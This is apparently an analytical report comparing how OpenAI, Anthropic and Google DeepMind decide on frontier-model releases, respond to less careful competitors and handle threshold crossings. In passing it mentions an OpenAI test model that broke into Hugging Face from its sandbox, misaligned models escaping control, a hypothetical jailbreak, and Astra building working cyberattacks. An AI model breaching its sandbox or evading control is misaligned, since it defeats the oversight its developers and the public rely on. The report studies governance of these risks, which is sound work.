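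Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Leadership must give the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes". The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. A release doesn't need prior approval from either.

The committee depends on Leadership for much of its information. In the 2023 text archived by AGORA, OpenAI said it was creating the SAG to help both its leadership and its board prepare for safety decisions. Version 2 sends the group's recommendations to Leadership and doesn't say that the committee will be told which ones Leadership rejects. The committee can ask for information, but it may not know that there is a rejected recommendation to ask about.

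The power to reverse a decision is much more useful if the committee learns of a dispute before launch. The board can order OpenAI to withdraw a model released through ChatGPT, although some harm may already have happened, but nobody can recall the copies once OpenAI publishes a model's weights.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee gained the power to require safety measures, up to and including halting a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to be satisfied with the restructuring plan, secured this power. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Version 2 of the framework predates the restructuring and mentions only the board's power to reverse decisions, so it understates what the committee can now do.

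### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and settles questions about what the policy means. OpenAI gives questions about interpretation to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer both approve each Risk Report and make "the ultimate determination" about the release or development plans that depend on it. Anthropic doesn't say what happens if they disagree. Read literally, the policy requires both to approve, so either one could block a plan by refusing to sign. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the officer or can remove them. If the chief executive can replace the officer, a refusal by the officer may only delay a release until someone else holds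 the job.

Anthropic's staff write comments on each draft of the report, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. After approving the report, the chief executive and the officer must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the staff comments. Staff objections should therefore reach people outside the chief executive's chain of command. This is probably the most useful protection in Anthropic's process, and OpenAI's framework has nothing equivalent.

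The board and the trust usually learn of a decision after it has been made. They must approve a Risk Report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed, meaning that Anthropic relies on the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' AI. The extra approval makes sense because a company that wants to launch will find this argument tempting.

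The trust's influence comes partly from outside the RSP. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic said in 2023 that they would choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trust had only a small role in the RSP until April 2026, when version 3.2 added regular briefings on model training, test results and safeguards, as well as the trust's powers over external review.

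These powers let the trust check whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound, but they don't let it stop a release. Anthropic doesn't say who decides whether a review is public or private. Either kind might persuade the board, but a public review would also put outside pressure on the company.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. About once a year, it hires an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its decisions were wise. OpenAI words some of its safeguards more strictly, but Anthropic's chief executive has less freedom than OpenAI's to change the rules alone.

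### Google DeepMind's councils

In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind gave three examples of bodies that would approve its response when a model set off an early warning in testing: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) The AGI Safety Council would also periodically check how the company was applying the framework.

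Google DeepMind's governance body must approve a safety case before general release, so on paper it can stop a launch, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises.

It is hard to tell how effective this veto is, because Google DeepMind's framework doesn't explain who appoints the councils, whether they vote, or which council handles which decision. It also doesn't say whether Google DeepMind's chief executive can sit on a council or overrule one, and it gives no role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Because Google DeepMind is part of a much larger business, Google executives could presumably settle a dispute between a council and the laboratory, but the framework doesn't mention this possibility.

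Google DeepMind's description of its council fits a group of senior safety staff whom nobody could overrule, which would be a stronger check than anything at OpenAI or Anthropic. It also fits a group of the executives responsible for the launch, which would add very little.

### A release that the reviewers oppose

Suppose each of the three companies has built Kestrel, the imaginary model that helps novices make known biological weapons, and each accepts that the model has crossed the relevant threshold. Four days before launch, testers find a jailbreak that gets a dangerous answer about once in 20 attempts. The internal reviewers want six weeks to fix it. The chief executive wants to launch on time and thinks monitoring will catch anyone who uses the jailbreak.

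At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve a launch against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). For example, if five of the group's seven members and its chair thought the safeguards weren't good enough, and the group recommended a six-week delay, the chief executive could still accept the remaining risk and approve the launch.

This doesn't clearly break OpenAI's rules. The chief executive has to claim that the existing safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the SAG's contrary assessment is only a recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee or the board could still stop the launch if they heard about the disagreement in time.

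OpenAI must keep a record of the SAG's decision and reasoning. Any employee can ask for a summary of the recommendation, so the dispute could become widely known inside the company. OpenAI must also publish its reasons for the release, but it doesn't promise to reveal that the SAG objected. A reader of Kestrel's system card might learn that the company considered the jailbreak and judged the risk acceptable, without learning that most of its advisers disagreed.

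Suppose Anthropic is about to approve a Risk Report that covers Kestrel, but its experts write that the safeguards are too weak, and several colleagues agree in their comments. If the Responsible Scaling Officer sides with the experts and refuses to approve the plan, the launch lacks a required approval. If the officer sides with the chief executive, the experts can't block the launch.

In that case the board and the trust receive the decision and the staff's objections. The board can use its general authority over the chief executive to intervene. The trust can ask for an outside review, but the reviewers would normally have 30 days to comment, and Kestrel could have been available for weeks by then. Anthropic has to tell the public why it thinks the benefits justify the risk, but it doesn't have to publish the objections.

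The process gives less protection if the launch falls between two Risk Reports. The officer must still approve relevant deployment decisions, but the duty to promptly send decisions and staff comments to the board and the trust applies to Risk Reports, so the trust might not hear about Kestrel until its next briefing.

At Google DeepMind, staff acknowledge the jailbreak in their safety case, and the council rejects the case, so Kestrel can't go on general release. The chief executive could ask for a stronger safety case or appeal to someone senior at Google, but the framework doesn't specify whether a successful appeal would count as approval. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with governments if a model at a CCL posed a serious risk to public safety that the company had not dealt with, which might apply to Kestrel. The public would see a model card if Google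 released Kestrel, but otherwise might never learn of the dispute.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree to the launch? | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major role | An internal governance body |
| Who can stop it if the chief executive wants it? | The Safety and Security Committee or the board | The officer, by refusing approval, or the board | The governance body, unless someone can overrule it |
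| Who must hear the reviewers' objections? | The chief executive or designee; the committee can ask | The board and the trust, after a Risk Report | Not stated |
| What does the public learn? | Test results, safeguards and the reasons for release | A partly redacted report that justifies the risk | What the model card contains |

One advantage of OpenAI's arrangement over the others is that responsibility is clear. If Kestrel helped someone cause a disaster, the chief executive could not say that a council had approved it. That may make a careful chief executive more careful, but it does little to restrain one who is confident and wrong, which is when an independent reviewer is most useful.

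### How employees can report a breach

A dispute like the one over Kestrel may reach the board only because an employee reports it. Any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework, or about how the company is implementing it, through a separate Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to take proportionate action if they prove true. The framework itself doesn't say who receives a report or whether the board hears about it.

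As of September 16, 2026, OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

Anthropic includes much more detail in the RSP itself:

- Employees can report anonymously or under their own names.
- They can choose between several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer.
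- If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among the recipients.
- The board receives an update every quarter on all reports, including those that Anthropic couldn't substantiate.
- If Anthropic confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, and it may tell the public.

Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation when they report possible violations. It won't impose non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in a way that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help, because the rules rely so much on judgment that employees may not know whether one has been broken.

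Anthropic's channel is for reporting possible noncompliance with the RSP. In the Kestrel case, if the chief executive and the officer both approve a launch that the experts think is reckless, they have followed the procedure, so there may be no breach to report. OpenAI's channel is broader. Employees can raise concerns about implementation as well as violations, which would more naturally cover a chief executive who keeps overruling the SAG. Anthropic is more specific about what happens after someone complains.

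Google DeepMind's framework doesn't describe a channel for reporting breaches. Employees may be able to use Google's general procedures, but the framework doesn't say that a report of a breach would reach any of the three councils.

### OpenAI's new decision points

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began to describe decisions at points earlier than deployment.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on September 28, 2026, concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI now believes companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It would like these documents to become full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level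 of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It is writing a framework to make these documentation practices official.

The safety reviews between stages that OpenAI described in November come later in a model's development. The resulting decisions may go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

OpenAI was still testing the model that broke into Hugging Face, so a stage review before internal deployment would have come too late to prevent the attack. Requiring a document that justifies each training run could make staff examine the sandbox and the monitoring earlier, provided that someone has the authority to stop a poorly justified run. OpenAI has made the SAG's part in the stage reviews sound optional, and version 2 still gives the chief executive the final decision. The new reviews therefore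 give people more chances to object, but no power to veto.

OpenAI announced that November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it is also letting outside assessors examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The Safety and Security Committee could be a natural audience for their findings.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the organisation from which METR grew, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, though he presented these as rough personal beliefs. He thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

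He also thinks that a developer can do a lot on its own, including slowing development when necessary. A member with these views seems more likely than most to ask for evidence before a launch and to press for a delay if the evidence is poor. But he is one member of a committee, and he said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices. He wants outsiders to judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify. Outsiders will find it difficult to judge the committee this way, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish what the committee asks for or when the committee changes a decision.

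## What each company may do if a competitor is less careful

A company that holds back a model for safety reasons can't stop a competitor from releasing a similar one with weaker protections. All three companies allow for this in their frameworks. OpenAI may lower its safeguards, within limits. Anthropic used to reserve a similar option, but since February 2026 it has promised to delay its work or strengthen its safeguards in certain competitive situations. Google DeepMind has said that how fully it adopts its measures may depend on what other companies do.

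These provisions rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can already get detailed help from one company's model, a second model that offers the same help may add little danger, though it would have been very dangerous had it come first.

### Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI put its competitor clause in section 4.3 of version 2, under the heading "Marginal risk". It anticipates that another developer might build or release a system with a High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. This could greatly increase the baseline risk, meaning the risk the world already faces, and OpenAI's own safeguards would then have less effect on the total. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires, on three conditions:

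- OpenAI assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025. Besides setting the three conditions, the clause limits any adjustment of safeguards to the capability area where the competitor has been careless, so a badly protected model that helps people make biological weapons doesn't allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI also can't act on a forecast that a competitor will be careless. A competitor's model can't change whether an OpenAI model is rated High in biology, because OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021.

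OpenAI described the trigger more narrowly in its announcement of the framework than in section 4.3. In the announcement, another developer has to release a high-risk system, but under section 4.3 developing one is enough. A competitor's unreleased model can still be dangerous, for example if spies could easily steal it, but OpenAI would struggle to confirm which safeguards protected it.

OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase in risk or say whether it must acknowledge a change before making it. It doesn't have to name the competitor. It promises to share evidence that it is still more protective, but doesn't say with whom, and it doesn't promise to restore its old safeguards if the competitor improves. Section 4.3 doesn't specify who makes the decision, so presumably OpenAI would follow its usual procedure, in which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises and the chief executive or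 a designee decides.

OpenAI's clause about competitors applies to Critical models as well as High ones. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival laboratory had released a similar one. They leave out the condition that OpenAI's safeguards be stronger than the rival's. Even without the clause, OpenAI could release a Critical model if its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The clause lets it do so with weaker safeguards.

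The clause is less clear about what OpenAI may do while it is still developing a Critical model. OpenAI lists the halt on development at Critical among its safeguard guidelines, so if it wanted an excuse to continue, it could argue that the halt is one of the safeguards it may adjust. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, because the next section calls for "extreme caution" with Critical models. But it hasn't published a Critical standard, so outsiders couldn't tell how far an adjusted standard fell below it.

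### How competitors' models affect an ordinary review

Competitors' models can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't use section 4.3. When the SAG judges whether the safeguards for a launch are good enough, OpenAI tells it to consider how capable the model is, what severe harm it could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". The SAG estimates this baseline by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence about their safeguards.

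OpenAI doesn't explain how the baseline should affect the result. The most natural interpretation is that a model needs less protection if similar models are already available with little protection. The baseline could also be a reason for more caution, for example if attackers could use a competitor's unprotected model to help break OpenAI's safeguards.

If the SAG treats a high baseline as a reason to accept weaker safeguards, OpenAI can reach the same result as under section 4.3 with less effort. It needs only public evidence about the competitor and doesn't have to confirm it rigorously. It also doesn't have to stay more protective than the competitor, or acknowledge the competitor's influence on the decision unless that influence was decisive for a major release. In theory, section 4.3 changes the standard while an ordinary review applies the existing one, but a competitor's unprotected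 model can justify the same release either way.

OpenAI could close this gap by promising to meet the conditions of section 4.3 whenever a competitor's model tips the balance in a review.

### Anthropic's original exception

Anthropic was the first of the three companies to write a provision about competitors. Williams and Freund trace how its wording changed. The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and in which AI would help with the defence.

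This exception was narrow because it required Anthropic to believe that continuing its own work could help prevent a disaster. A competitor having a popular product and poor safeguards wouldn't have been enough.

Anthropic widened the exception in the second version of its policy, from October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections. In return, it promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk down to an acceptable level. OpenAI's April 2025 clause permits much the same thing, but only after the competitor has acted.

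OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic promised to push for a solution that would apply to everyone, but section 4.3 doesn't require OpenAI to do this.

Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, although in principle it made all of the policy's commitments conditional, as Williams and Freund point out.

### Anthropic's promises in version 3

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it also lowered its default level of protection. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level, which it could lower if competitors were less careful. It now promises to do more than its default if its competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

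Anthropic set out these promises in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which describes three situations. Two involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has made a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it were six months ahead, it might have to wait up to about six months, but a careless competitor could end the delay by catching up.

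In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is about to have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed the overall protection those competitors provide, as far as it can tell, and delay its work until it does.

In the third situation, a competitor adopts an individual safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could adopt for about the same cost or less. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime. Williams and Freund consider this a valuable addition because it encourages a race to the top, and they hope other companies will copy it.

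Anthropic's two promises to delay don't cover what may be the most likely situation. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all close to automating AI research, and one of the competitors has weak safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors aren't all careful. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework is meant for this situation, and OpenAI could respond by lowering its safeguards. Anthropic wouldn't have to slow down, but it would still have to carry out the plans it has promised to follow whatever its competitors do.

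OpenAI's rule is safer than Anthropic's when information about competitors is scarce. OpenAI keeps its normal safeguards unless it can confirm that a competitor has been careless, so if it knew nothing about its competitors, it couldn't use section 4.3 to loosen them. Anthropic doesn't have to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so if it knew nothing about them, its promises to delay would have no effect. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of the situations applies, and in that case it has to use its best judgment.

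### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Anthropic can still make a marginal risk argument, which holds that a model adds little to the total risk, but it has attached more duties to that argument than OpenAI attached to baseline risk. If Anthropic thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, it must say so in its Risk Reports, even if the model adds little to the total.

If Anthropic also concludes that systems like its own create a high level of risk across the industry, and its decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, its report must cover four more subjects: how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how that comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It may also need approval from the board and the trust.

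These rules make it difficult for Anthropic to secretly rely on a competitor's carelessness. OpenAI's framework is better in another respect, because Section 4.3 requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the competitor, while Anthropic only has to explain itself and get approval when it justifies a decision by marginal risk.

Anthropic promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons, but OpenAI could lower its safeguards against the same danger under section 4.3 of its framework.

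Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is debatable, because Anthropic may be unable to avoid the risks from another company's models, but that company can say the same about Anthropic's. If every company treats the others' risks as fixed, no company takes responsibility for the total risk.

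### Google DeepMind's condition

In version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended some of its safeguards to the whole industry, saying they would protect society effectively only if other relevant companies provided similar protection. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether those companies adopted similar ones.

Google DeepMind's statement is less precise than OpenAI's clause, which came out two months later. Google DeepMind didn't describe an event that would trigger a change, promise to announce the change, or promise to remain more careful than the least careful company. It also said that it might not adopt a measure in the first place, whereas OpenAI's clause covers lowering a standard OpenAI has already set.

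OpenAI must also do better than the less careful competitor before it can lower its standard, while Google DeepMind can accept security that matches the protection of similar models.

The table lists the provisions in order of date.

| Provision | What sets it off | What the company may or must do | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 1 (September 2023) | A reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions | Loosening |
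| Anthropic, RSP 2 (October 2024) | Another developer passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent protections | May lower its safeguards; must press for US regulation | Loosening |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (February 2025) | Other companies not adopting similar protections | May decline to adopt some measures | Holding back |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A High or Critical system that a competitor has built or released without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must stay above the competitor | Loosening, with a floor |
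| Anthropic, RSP 3 (February 2026) | A clear lead with a highly capable model | Must delay until it can argue that it has contained the risk | Delaying |
| Anthropic, RSP 3 (February 2026) | Careful competitors with highly capable models | Must match them, and delay until it does | Delaying |
| Anthropic, RSP 3 (February 2026) | A better safeguard at a competitor, at a similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it | Tightening |

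### A small risk added to a large one

Section 4.3 depends heavily on its first condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase. The figures in the following example are invented. Kestrel, the imaginary OpenAI model that helps novices make known biological weapons, has strong safeguards, and each year there is a 0.01 percent chance that someone uses it in an attack that kills 10,000 people. If OpenAI loosened the safeguards, the chance would rise to 0.1 percent.

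A competitor then releases an equally capable model with almost no safeguards, and the chance of such an attack using that model is 5 percent a year. For simplicity, the table adds the chances together.

| Situation | Risk from the competitor | Risk from Kestrel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competing model, strong safeguards | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| No competing model, looser safeguards | 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
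| Careless competitor, strong safeguards | 5% | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| Careless competitor, looser safeguards | 5% | 0.10% | 5.10% |

Without the competitor, loosening the safeguards would multiply the total risk by ten. Once the competitor has released its model, loosening them would increase the total risk by less than 2 percent. OpenAI could plausibly conclude that this increase isn't meaningful, so the change would meet the first condition.

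But the added risk is 0.09 percentage points in both cases. If each attack kills 10,000 people, that is an average of nine extra deaths a year (0.0009 × 10,000). The competitor's model makes those deaths a smaller share of the total but doesn't reduce their number.

OpenAI could also add more risk if its competitor were more careless. If the competitor's model created a risk of 20 percent a year, OpenAI could add 0.36 percentage points, or an average of 36 extra deaths a year, and still raise the total by less than 2 percent. A company that judged "meaningful" by proportion could therefore do more damage the greater the existing danger was.

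The example is unfair to OpenAI in one way, because it assumes that nobody who gets help from the loosened Kestrel could have got it elsewhere. Many of them could use the competitor's model. If nine out of ten could get the same help there, loosening Kestrel's safeguards would add only 0.009 percentage points, or about one death a year on average. This is the best version of the marginal risk argument, because the extra harm is actually smaller and doesn't just look small beside a large total.

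OpenAI doesn't say which of these arguments would satisfy its first condition. It could require itself to show that attackers would get the same help elsewhere, and to estimate the absolute amount of harm its change would add. The argument from proportion would then not be enough on its own.

The better argument also applies to only some dangers. A person who wants help with a weapon can choose the least protected model, so a second unprotected model may make little difference. But each misaligned model adds its own danger, because a competitor losing control of its model doesn't make OpenAI's models any less likely to escape control. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between these cases.

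### How several companies could lower the floor together

OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards more protective than its competitor's "to avoid a race to the bottom". This commitment limits how far one company can lower its safeguards, but it works less well if several companies have the same clause.

Suppose three companies have each copied section 4.3, and experts need 100 hours to break any of their safeguards. A fourth company without such a clause releases a model whose safeguards experts can break in 20 hours. The first company lowers its protection to 60 hours, the second to 40 and the third to 30. All three are still more protective than the fourth, but the weakest protection among them has fallen from 100 hours to 30. If the fourth company then feels less pressure to improve and cuts its own figure to 10 hours, the other three can lower theirs again.

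If protection had only one measure, the three companies couldn't fall below the fourth. But real safeguards have several parts, and a company can choose the part on which it looks best. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two companies, Alder and Birch, start with the same protections. Experts need 100 hours to get past each company's refusals, and each company's monitors catch 90 percent of the people who misuse its models.

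| Step | Alder | Birch | What the company making the cut can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 hours, 90% caught | 100 hours, 90% caught | |
| Alder weakens its monitoring | 100 hours, 60% caught | 100 hours, 90% caught | Alder is more protective than a third company with almost no safeguards |
| Birch weakens its refusals | 100 hours, 60% caught | 50 hours, 90% caught | Birch catches more abusers than Alder |
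| Alder weakens its refusals | 70 hours, 60% caught | 50 hours, 90% caught | Alder's refusals are harder to break than Birch's |
| Birch weakens its monitoring | 70 hours, 60% caught | 50 hours, 70% caught | Birch still catches more abusers than Alder |

Alder and Birch are now both worse on both measures than when they started. Each can still point to something it does better than the other, and each can say that the other acted carelessly.

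The first condition may not stop this, because each company compares its next step with a baseline that already includes the previous steps. If each of the four cuts increased the total risk by 2 percent, each increase might not look meaningful on its own, but together they would raise the risk by about 8 percent.

thezvi raised this problem in a commentary on version 2, worrying that two laboratories could each claim that the other was the reckless one. He suggested that OpenAI's protections should have to be a "clear superset" of the competitor's, with a trusted third party making the comparison. In other words, OpenAI would have to do everything the competitor does and more. Under this rule Birch couldn't have made its first cut, because its refusals would have become weaker than Alder's.

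He also wanted OpenAI's model to be no more capable than the competitor's. This matters because section 4.3 compares only safeguards. If the competitor's model had barely reached High and OpenAI's was close to Critical, OpenAI could have somewhat better safeguards and still create much more risk.

### The case for the clause

The best reason to allow some loosening of strict safeguards is that they can block or slow down legitimate biologists and security researchers. If criminals can get the same help from a competitor, a company may be hindering this legitimate work without preventing many attacks.

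Having a rule in advance is also better than having none, because a company under commercial pressure could otherwise loosen its safeguards and find reasons afterwards. OpenAI has at least said what it would have to show before doing so, and it must acknowledge the change publicly, so it can't loosen its safeguards secretly without breaking its own framework.

thezvi, who is critical of most of version 2, partly defends the clause. He thinks it creates good incentives if everyone can agree about what counts as a dangerous capability. A company that releases a dangerous model recklessly would gain less from it, because its competitors could follow, and OpenAI would be drawing attention to the company's behaviour. He wants OpenAI to go further by naming the company, explaining what it did, and saying why this forces OpenAI to break a promise. I would expect public naming to be a real deterrent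 for a company with a reputation to protect, though probably not for one that doesn't mind being known as reckless.

### The case against it

OpenAI benefits from loosening its safeguards, and it also judges whether the conditions for doing so hold. It decides whether a competitor has been careless, whether the added risk is meaningful, and whether its own safeguards are still better. Outsiders can easily check only whether it made an announcement. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic's old exception gave the company a reason to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. OpenAI's first condition gives it the same incentive.

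thezvi also thinks it would be easy for a company to use the clause as an excuse when it doesn't really apply, especially if the competitor is well behind. He adds that careful safeguards are probably in OpenAI's own interest anyway. If Meta, xAI or DeepSeek behaves recklessly, he argues, that alone doesn't make it a good idea for OpenAI to do the same.

Critics quoted in the press in April 2025 were harsher. Goldman and Kahn quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who said the company was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure really governs its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

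Tegmark was criticising the whole industry's race to build smarter-than-human AI, so his statement has little bearing on this clause. Marcus is right that OpenAI can change its requirements in response to competition, as OpenAI itself says. But the criticised line came from OpenAI's short announcement, and Goldman and Kahn quoted it without the conditions that follow. Those conditions make the clause considerably better than a general permission to copy the least careful company.

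How freely OpenAI can respond to a less careful competitor depends largely on how strictly it interprets "rigorously confirm". According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company said in November 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If so, it will rarely be able to confirm that a competitor's safeguards are worse.

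Comparing capabilities is also difficult. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposes for shared thresholds, is hard to compare between laboratories. The published values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

The clause in section 4.3 would be easiest to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, since OpenAI could test both its abilities and its protections, and much harder to apply to a model that a competitor uses only internally. OpenAI would therefore have few opportunities to use the clause under a faithful reading, but many under a loose one.

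### Whether anyone has used these provisions

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked section 4.3 as of December 2026. Instead, it wrote in November that it was pausing internal training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it cited its uncertainty about other laboratories as a reason for shared standards, which would keep careful companies from falling behind. Such standards would also remove much of the reason for section 4.3, and OpenAI may change the clause when it rewrites the framework.

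OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment under section 4.3, but it could consider baseline risk at every launch without saying so. This makes it harder to know whether competitors' models have influenced an ordinary SAG review.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have used its old exception before replacing it. In July 2026, it still wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

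Anthropic's new promises may already matter, because it declared its threshold for automated AI research met in November 2026. The promise to delay would apply if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same point. Its explanation for the six-week training delay doesn't make clear whether its position relative to competitors played a part. Anthropic hasn't promised to announce when it believes one of the three situations applies.

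Google DeepMind's framework has no formal clause to invoke if a competitor is less careful. If the company decided not to adopt a measure because other companies hadn't, the framework wouldn't require it to disclose this, and there is no public sign that it has made such a decision.

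## What happened when models reached the thresholds

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both declared that their models crossed thresholds, and in 2026 both delayed training runs and releases. Only some of the delays resulted from these declarations. Several of the longest followed security incidents or came from decisions that neither framework required.

### Early crossings, declared as a precaution

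On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had not applied to any earlier model. It did so because it could no longer argue convincingly that the model was unable to help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic hadn't shown that Opus 4 could do this, but its policy was to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could make a convincing argument otherwise. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

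OpenAI reasoned similarly that summer. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's models were approaching High in biology in June 2025, when it set out the safeguards it was preparing. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

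Declaring a threshold crossed as a precaution puts protections in place early, which is sensible when tests can't settle whether a model has crossed it. But such a declaration is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. Nine months after applying ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for more advanced weapons. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but found this conclusion harder to support than it had for earlier models. It revised the threshold's definition in May. Outsiders have begun to check its work on biology. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had published a pilot review of one Risk Report and was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the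 next, from August. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, which weakens the check.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical cybersecurity abilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet rated the model Critical.

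Before it had a final answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. By August 18, OpenAI had cleared some of Astra's training and evaluations to continue, but a significant number of other workloads were still paused. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

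On September 1 OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a rating it had never given a model before. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test's answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and used far less computation. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and built working attacks from them.

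The published evidence is narrower than the threshold, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems and work without human intervention. OpenAI described results on one browser and one operating system, along with the benchmarks, and judged the evidence as a whole. If it erred, it was probably too cautious, because it could have cited the word "many" to avoid the rating.

### The safeguards OpenAI relied on

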